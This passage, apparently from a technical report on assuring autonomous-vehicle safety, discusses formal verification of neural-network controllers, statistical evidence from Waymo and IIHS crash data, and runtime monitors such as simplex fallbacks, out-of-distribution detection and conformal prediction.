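Whether a tool can prove a network's properties depends on more than the network's size. The largest network in the table has 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but they round their internal values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of their properties. In 36 of the 45 cases, this is because the property is false, meaning that the network assigns at least one image within the permitted range to a different sign.

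A developer should not expect the overall success rate of 94 per cent on a new network. Participants vote on which groups of problems enter the main track, which favours problems their tools can handle. But the designers of several groups removed the easy problems beforehand, and a developer preparing a safety argument can wait longer than 20 minutes for an answer.

### A network in a loop with a vehicle

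The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at one moment. Proving them does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the pilot responds, where the aircraft go next and what the network then advises. To prove a property of the whole encounter, the verifier has to analyze the network and the aircraft's motion together, as a loop, over time.

The verifier computes the reachable set, which is every state the system can reach from the given starting states. It bounds all the commands the network could issue anywhere in the starting set, then uses the equations of motion to bound where those commands could take the vehicle during the next control step. The result becomes the starting set for the step after. If the computed set contains no unsafe states, the modelled system stays clear of them too. However, the computed set is normally larger than the true one,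 so an overlap with unsafe states may reflect either a real danger or loose bounds.

Loose bounds can grow quickly in a loop. Suppose the shuttle starts within 10 cm of the centre of its lane, and at each step a steering controller removes half of the remaining offset. After ten steps the shuttle is within a tenth of a millimetre of the centre. Interval arithmetic, however, puts the initial offset between −10 and 10 cm and the correction between −5 and 5 cm, so it puts their sum between −15 and 15 cm. Each step multiplies the range by 1.5, and after ten steps the calculated bound is 5.8 metres either side of the centre.

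The error is the same as in the small network, because the calculation ignores that the correction depends on the offset. A tool that stores the correction as "−0.5 times the offset" gets the exact answer. Real networks and vehicles do not follow such simple formulas, so the tools add an error term to each formula. Tran and Xiang point out that approximation error accumulates from layer to layer within a network, and a closed loop runs the whole network again at every control step.

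*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such loops. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. All four tools proved in less than four seconds of computing that the car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, although one assumed that the network acts continuously instead of every tenth of a second. The proofs cover initial gaps between 79 and 100 metres, but the initial speed of each car can vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

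Verification results can depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave, as a simplified aircraft encounter shows. An aircraft about 130 feet above another is descending towards it, and neural networks advise the pilot once a second. The property to be proved is that the aircraft stays more than 100 feet above or below the other for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove this for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always makes the least helpful choice, the property holds only at 19.5. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the tools found violations under both assumptions, but the networks did not cause all of them. Under the model's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other at either of those rates comes within 100 feet even with the strongest climb available.

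In other cases the tools reached no answer. A controller for docking a spacecraft behaved well in simulation, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of starting velocities was halved. Verifying a controller that balances a pole on a cart was also hard for most tools, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect the frequent control steps are the cause. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so error accumulates over 500 steps in ten seconds.

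Splitting the starting set helps here too, but the proof can take a long time. CROWN-Reach, a tool related to α,β-CROWN, divided the starting states of a small drone into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour to prove that the drone settles at the right height. A developer can also train the network so that it is easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that a conventionally trained robot controller avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, but only 2.3 seconds for a controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Such training is useful for a developer who has to repeat the proof after every update. However, no network in this comparison had more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs.

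### Why cameras are the hardest case

These controllers receive measurements such as distances and speeds, but the shuttle's detector receives pixels. Because of the semantic gap, nobody can write a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train one.

An engineer can define the set of images that differ only slightly from one labelled photograph. The usual property, called local robustness, is that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to a small amount, often one or two steps out of 255. A proof of this rules out errors caused by some deliberate alterations and some sensor noise. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover the same pedestrian standing a metre to the left, because that shift changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

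The competition's indoor-object problems represent physical change more closely, because their image sets include the images a camera would record if it moved. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a shuttle on cobblestones.

Developers can train networks to pass more of these proofs, but training for larger changes lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers that sort small pictures into ten classes. One trained to withstand changes of 2 steps per pixel gets 84 per cent of test pictures right, and the verifier can prove that 66 per cent stay right under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent, and both pairs of figures are too low for a pedestrian detector in a town.

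### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving images out of the proof. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways of doing this. One is a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. For example, a contract might require a lane detector to estimate the distance to the lane centre to within 20 cm. The engineer then uses established methods for systems without learned parts to prove that the rest of the vehicle is safe whenever the contract holds.

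The contract itself remains unproved. It relates the estimate to the car's real position, which is not in the network's formula, so tools like α,β-CROWN cannot verify it. Developers check it against recorded data for which they know the true position. They can also start with a contract strict enough for the safety proof and narrow the range of conditions until the data satisfy it. Researchers have used this method to find the lighting conditions and sun angles in which a simulated aircraft can land by camera. For the town shuttle, it could replace "not in low sun" with a minimum sun angle in degrees.

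A strict contract fails if the detector misses a single pedestrian, so another approach models perception with probabilities. Suppose the shuttle's developers test the detector on 1,000 labelled images of pedestrians 12 to 15 metres away and 1,000 of pedestrians 9 to 12 metres away. It misses 100 of the distant people and 20 of the nearer ones. In a simplified model, the detector gets one chance in each band, and the shuttle fails to stop in time if it misses both:

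0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The rates are estimates, so the developers replace them with confidence intervals. With 95 per cent confidence that both limits hold, the miss rates are at most about 12 and 3.1 per cent, which raises the bound to about 0.0037, or 1 in 270. For a real system, a program called a probabilistic model checker does the same calculation over thousands of combinations of position, speed and estimate. Mitra and colleagues describe its use to find the probability that an aircraft steering by camera leaves the taxiway.

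This calculation again assumes that misses are independent. If everyone the detector misses at close range is someone it also missed farther away, the shuttle fails 1 time in 50, not 1 in 500. Developers can reduce this error by adding clothing or lighting to the model's states, if they know that these matter and have enough labelled images of each combination.

The test images must also resemble the place where the shuttle will drive. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, include this check in their guarantee. They build a model with confidence intervals from data gathered in one environment and compute the highest probability of failure that the intervals allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true error rates there fall within the model's intervals.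 The resulting guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β".

Suppose the developers in the shuttle example take 300 new images of nearer pedestrians in November. If the detector misses 6 of them, the same 2 per cent as before, there is about an 80 per cent chance that its true November miss rate is within the 3.1 per cent limit, assuming that all rates were equally plausible beforehand. More images at the same miss rate would raise that chance. If the detector instead misses 18 of the 300, the chance falls below 1 per cent, and the safety bound of 1 in 270 has almost no support in November. The developers could widen the intervals to cover the new data, but this would weaken the safety bound.

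Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images of its position. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. Both tasks are far simpler than driving on a street, where many more things can change at once.

Researchers have also replaced the camera with a second network that generates images. For an aircraft on a taxiway, the generator produces the view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier then treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs. Nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems of this kind. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce, but data are still needed to check whether those images include what a real camera would see on a wet taxiway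 at dusk.

Farrell and colleagues describe a project on an underwater vehicle that combined several of these steps. Researchers verified parts of its control loop and the networks that interpret its sonar, checked their models in simulation, and recomputed reachable sets during operation to allow for disturbances such as currents.

### What a completed proof covers

A completed proof about a control loop shows that the model satisfies a property until a given time, from every starting state in a given set and under every disturbance within given limits. Like a test result, the proof no longer applies once the developer retrains the network. It also depends on the equations in the model, so it does not cover a shuttle whose brakes are weaker than those in the model. The car-following proof covers only the first 5 seconds, so it does not rule out a later collision.

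Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while the vehicle's computer rounds numbers, which creates a further gap. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Rounding matters only in cases very close to the limit, and an engineer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter property than the vehicle needs.

The verifier may also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one such answer. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may suit those networks better, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Incorrect proofs would be hard to detect there because the designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and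 the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere in the competition. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can run two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

Within these limits, a proof is stronger than any number of passed tests, and it gives developers a list of assumptions to check. The vehicle can check some of these assumptions while driving, such as the limit on glare, and switch to a simpler controller with its own proof if an assumption fails. No similar check can show whether the developers chose the right property to prove. Even if Navya had proved that its Las Vegas shuttle always stops 3 metres from an obstacle, the truck would still have backed into it.

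## What miles on the road can show

Unlike a proof, a vehicle's crash record on public roads tests the requirements as well as the design, because the vehicle has to cope with real brakes, weather and people. But fatal crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, about one person died for every 92 million miles driven. A fleet could cover that distance without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

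### Miles without a failure

Suppose failures of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If that chance is only 5 per cent, a fleet that gets through n miles without a failure has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below r. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

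n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive three times the average distance between failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, applied this to the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a test based on injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one. Both distances are minimums, because they assume that no death or injury occurs. A single death would raise the first from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

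Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that a fleet is no worse than people. Showing that it is 20 per cent better takes much longer, because the tester has to distinguish two similar numbers. Over a distance in which human driving would lead to N deaths, such a fleet would have about 0.8N, and chance typically moves that count by about √(0.8N). For the gap of 0.2N to be significant at the 95 per cent level, it must be 1.645 times as large as this variation:

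0.2N = 1.645 × √(0.8N), so N ≈ 54.

At the human rate, 54 deaths correspond to 5 billion miles. After that many miles, the fleet still has only an even chance of passing, because its death count is as likely to fall above 0.8N as below it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 per cent chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. Showing an improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

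### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the same arithmetic, a fleet that is far safer than human drivers needs many fewer miles to show it, particularly for common kinds of crash. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways.

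| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events. It treats the human figures as exact, so the intervals account for chance variation but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

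The count of three serious-injury crashes could easily change. Waymo marks a case "unknown" until it has the police report, and only then classifies an injury as serious. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of serious injuries in June 2026, when a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo. Yet the published figures imply three serious-injury crashes both in Waymo's March update and in June. A fourth would lower the reduction only to 93 per cent.

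The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88.

### An independent count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. There were 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, but many were duplicates or updates, and the researchers reduced them to 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that took place off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They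 also excluded two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

Most of these were too minor for a person to have reported. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a famous name. They counted the 80 incidents for which they answered "yes" and the 79 for which they answered "maybe", together 22 per cent of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of which had no human driver.

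Waymo's driverless cars had covered 49.96 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, again without freeways. At that rate Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so its 64 give a ratio of 0.315, or 68 per cent fewer. The relative error of a count of 64 is about 1/√64, or 12.5 per cent. To get a 95 per cent interval, one divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), which is about 1.28:

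0.315 / 1.28 ≈ 0.25 and 0.315 × 1.28 ≈ 0.40.

Chance alone therefore leaves a reduction of between 60 and 75 per cent. The results for single cities are less certain:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
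| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

Austin's result is too uncertain to rule out much, and San Francisco's only just rules out no improvement. The expected crashes in the four cities add up to 192, not 203, because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than people did. Using 192 changes the overall reduction only from 68 to 67 per cent.

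The researchers' judgement about what people report matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting only the 25 clear cases would make the reduction 88 per cent, while counting all 372 would put Waymo 83 per cent above the human rate. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But these shares imply about 180 incidents, slightly more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would be nearer 60 per cent.

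The study also helps explain the rear-end crashes. In those involving two vehicles, a Waymo ran into the car ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Better driving by a Waymo can more easily prevent it from hitting the car ahead than from being hit from behind.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. It includes them among the crashes with serious injury or worse, of which it counts three, so at most three crashes in the comparison were fatal. At least one was. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) identifies it as a January 2025 collision in San Francisco, in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (Boing Boing, 2025) describes a September 2025 crash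 near Phoenix, in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of an empty Waymo. Waymo's figures for Phoenix imply one crash with serious injury or worse, which is probably this one.

In the areas the IIHS study covered, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true number is two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 6 per cent chance of doing so well. If it is three, the chance is 15 per cent. The record so far is encouraging but falls short of the usual 95 per cent standard for concluding that Waymo is safer.

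Neither Waymo appears to have caused the death, but excluding such crashes would be unfair unless the human figures also excluded blameless drivers.

The safety engineer Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without any deaths to match the average driver. Waymo was then giving 50,000 rides a week. It now drives about 50 million miles in three months, so distance is no longer the main obstacle, but Waymo has not remained free of deaths.

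In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered that we don't know. That is still true for deaths. The differences in injury rates are too large to be due to chance, so the dispute there is over whether the comparison is fair.

### Crashes that people do not report

NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries. A robotaxi company has to report nearly everything, and its sensors record even light contact. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

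Waymo adjusts human crash rates for under-reporting with a national estimate, which it accepts may not suit every city. It does not adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any under-reporting of those makes human drivers look safer than they are.

### Which streets and which drivers

Crowded streets have more crashes per mile, and Waymo's customers often want to go there. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by how much its own cars drive there. For San Francisco, this gives a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate in the IIHS study, which covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not adjust for unreported crashes.

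Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only about 50 per cent below the IIHS figure. The choice of streets therefore greatly affects the size of the improvement, but not its direction. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

Critics also object that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. In July 2026 a group at Hunter College and the campaign organisation Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers instead, but it has since retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The retracted comparison had put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that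 of the professional drivers.

The result was weak even before the retraction. It relied on only three Waymo crashes, so Waymo's true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four times the professionals' rate. It also compared New York with other cities. The revised report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. The request is reasonable, but Waymo replies that no public data give both the crashes and the mileage of such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

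The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles of robotaxi driving. The robotaxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment.

Empty cars affect the injury comparison too. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

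### Mileage from the company

No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The IIHS study also relied on that figure, so only its treatment of crashes is independent of Waymo. If Waymo overstated its mileage, its crash rate would look too low. But if its true rate equaled that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to report about three times its actual mileage to produce the IIHS result, or more than five times to produce the result of its own injury comparison.

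An observer quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said the data are available to anyone who wants to do it. Outsiders can use those data to check the calculations, but they would need an audit to verify the mileage.

The crash reports also come from the companies. NHTSA can investigate them, and in 2024 it announced a consent order with Cruise, a rival of Waymo, for failing to report one crash fully. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had removed information from nearly all the crash descriptions in the reports and blanked out some completely. The injury categories do not match those police use, and the forms do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it.

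A change to the reporting rules in June 2025 reduced the number of trivial reports. A crash without injuries and with less than $1,000 of damage now counts only if the automated car struck something or no other vehicle was involved (Waymo, 2025). The data therefore omit minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. No database of human drivers' crashes has this exclusion, so Waymo stopped comparing property-damage crashes. Its comparisons of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are unaffected.

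IIHS wants companies to file one main record per crash, use the police injury scale and report their mileage by month and place. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current reporting system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

### Software that changed during the count

Strictly speaking, the 271.3 million miles were driven by a mixture of software versions, some of which are no longer in use. The federal report on the Tempe death, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the software as "Version 10", while Platform Aeronaut's copy of a report from June 2026 lists "Version 11".

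Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to measure a technology's overall effect, and that dividing the miles by version would make each result less certain. These are good reasons to pool the miles when estimating whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but the pooled result doesn't establish that the current version is as safe as the average.

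Waymo now drives enough miles to examine versions separately for injury crashes. It drove 50 million miles from April to June 2026, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes. A version as good as Waymo's average would have about 34, which is enough to measure its rate to within about a third. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so no single version is likely to stay on the road long enough for a useful comparison of fatal crash rates.

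### Why this evidence comes after release

Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened the service to the public. At the human rate in the IIHS study, that distance would produce about a third of a police-reported crash on average, so even a crash-free record would have been almost no evidence of safety. Earlier test miles could not provide that evidence either, because a supervisor was on board to prevent the crashes that testers would need to count. Waymo therefore had to release the service before it could collect the mileage that now serves as evidence of its safety. Kalra and Paddock foresaw this problem in 2016 and recommended pilot schemes under rules that regulators would revise as results came in. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case and later uses its crash record to check them.

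When the service moves to a new city, the older results are a reason for optimism, but the streets and the other drivers are different. Local evidence can accumulate quickly, as it has in Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the company's first 5.4 million miles there, and that Waymo had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time. The figures for all injuries are far more informative. By June 2026 Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta where human drivers would have had 56, a reduction of between 74 and 95 per cent. These results are still weak evidence for a town with snow, since none of Waymo's current cities gets much.

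Waymo's record doesn't transfer to other companies, whose sensors, software and testing may be quite different. The IIHS study counted 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that people would probably have reported, but without the cars' mileage, nobody can turn that count into a comparable rate.

Smaller operators may never collect enough miles. If the town in the earlier examples ran ten shuttles for 50 miles a day each, they would cover 182,500 miles a year and take about 1,500 years to reach 275 million. Even showing that their injury crash rate is below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles would take more than four years without an injury crash. After every significant software update, it would also be unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

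## Monitoring the system in operation and falling back safely

A town with only ten shuttles must rely mainly on evidence from before release, such as proofs and test scores. That evidence is valid only under certain assumptions, such as how strong the brakes are or what the streets look like. A runtime monitor checks these assumptions while the shuttle drives and triggers a safe response when one no longer holds.

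*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) describes a trend from establishing correctness during design towards providing assurance at run time. It also argues that simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to validate a whole system, so monitors supplement the evidence gathered before deployment.

### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex arrangement combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple proven one, and a switch between them. In the town shuttle, the planner is the capable controller and drives nearly all the time. When danger approaches, the switch gives control to the simple one, called the safety controller, which only brakes in a straight line until the shuttle stops.

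The switch has to act while braking can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how the switch can calculate, in every cycle, what would happen if the capable controller stayed in charge for one more cycle and the safety controller then took over. If the system would break a limit, the safety controller takes over immediately.

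Suppose the shuttle's switch runs this check every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take hold half a second after it decides. The shuttle must stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, the switching distance is

5.56 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 5.56² / (2 × 4) + 2 ≈ 3.3 + 3.9 + 2 = 9.2 metres.

At 10 km/h the distance is 4.6 metres. These figures assume that the pedestrian stands still. Someone walking towards the faster shuttle at 1.4 metres per second covers another 2.8 metres before it stops, which raises the distance to 12 metres.

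The switching distance also depends on how hard the shuttle can brake. If rain halves the deceleration, the distance for a stationary pedestrian rises from 9.2 to 13 metres. A switch still set to 9.2 metres would act too late, and the shuttle could hit the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. Using 13 metres in all weather would prevent this, but on dry days the safety controller would interrupt many approaches that the planner could have handled gently. A vehicle can calculate its recoverable states more exactly as it drives, for instance with reachable sets, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes the computation this requires. Approximations that need less computation tend to make the switch act earlier than necessary.

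The arrangement is particularly useful for software that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when they change the capable controller, because the proof covers only the switch and the safety controller. The shuttle's developer could therefore update the planner every month and keep the same proof.

However, the original arrangement protects only against faults in the capable controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the safety controller run correctly in every cycle. They also need correct information. If the switch takes its list of pedestrians from the learned detector, it will not react to anyone the detector misses. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the arrangement to perception. On the shuttle, a simple program could use the lidar to report any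 solid object in the path without deciding what it is. Engineers could check this program more easily than a neural network, but it might stop the shuttle for a drifting plastic bag.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes a similar arrangement for unmanned aircraft. It lets developers use a component that has not gone through aviation's usual development process, such as a neural network, if assured components monitor it and can take over. Developers define an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the recovery function takes control. For the shuttle, the limit would be 2 metres from a stationary pedestrian and the threshold would be 9.2 metres.

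Developers must also identify the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function works, and may use the system only in those conditions. If the shuttle's lidar monitor fails in fog and its brakes are too weak on ice, the protection covers neither fog nor ice, even though the brakes work in fog.

The standard requires developers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It also recommends that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent "chattering", or frequent switching back and forth. The shuttle could easily chatter because its switching distance shrinks as it slows. The planner would regain control, speed up and trigger the fallback again, jolting the passengers each time. Returning control to the planner only after a complete stop would prevent this.

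### Results from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the unproven controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

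Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents. This is strong evidence that a simple fallback can work in service, though the count does not show how often the system intervened needlessly. The system's task is easier than the shuttle's in one respect, because it has to avoid stationary ground rather than pedestrians who can step into its path.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on a modified F-16. Instead of switching, their system blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

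command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the states in which the backup still works, and β sets how quickly control shifts to the backup. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5 per cent at h = 3, 37 per cent at h = 1 and 100 per cent at the edge.

In five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The system completed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model to prevent the overshoots. All the tests used a human pilot,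 so they do not show how well the system would supervise one trained by machine learning.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A switching distance helps little if the shuttle perceives the street incorrectly. Developers therefore add a second kind of monitor, which estimates whether the current input resembles the training data. It typically scores each image, for example by comparing the network's internal values with those for training images, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

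Inputs can be unfamiliar because known objects look different or because the objects themselves are new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on daytime images and then used at night, when people and vehicles look different. The first electric scooter in a town is an example of a new object.

Such a monitor can raise a false alarm on a familiar image or miss an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Researchers often fix one error rate at 5 per cent and report the other. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) did this using Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mainly German cities, as the familiar images and Indian roads as the unfamiliar ones. The other error rate was 0.79 and 0.85 per cent with two statistical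 methods, but 99.67 per cent with U3HS, a method from research on detecting unknown objects. U3HS usually rated the Indian roads as more familiar than the German ones.

A developer therefore cannot assume that a monitor that detects unfamiliar objects will also detect unfamiliar surroundings. *TASTE* (2026) likewise found that performance varied substantially with the dataset and the type of change. The two good results may also overstate performance, because the collections probably differ in their cameras as well as their streets. Glare on a familiar street could be harder to detect.

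Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the shuttle's monitor catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of familiar ones. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise nearly 300 false alarms an hour. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine. The shuttle could wait for several alarms in a row before slowing down, but an odd shopfront might trigger that many.

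Researchers also disagree about which alarms are false. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* treats changed surroundings as something to report, whereas a benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts familiar objects as familiar even when the image has changed. For the shuttle, it matters more whether the detector still finds people, so an alarm about snow is useful only if the snow hides pedestrians.

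### Bounding errors with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It uses past errors to calculate how much room to leave for the next one, without any assumption about the shape of their distribution. Suppose the shuttle predicts where each pedestrian will be two seconds later. The developers record 999 approaches to pedestrians, called calibration runs, and note the largest prediction error in each. They want a bound that the next run will exceed at most 1 per cent of the time. They sort the 999 errors and take number

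(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990,

counting from the smallest. If the 990th error is 0.8 metres, the planner leaves an extra 0.8 metres around each predicted position.

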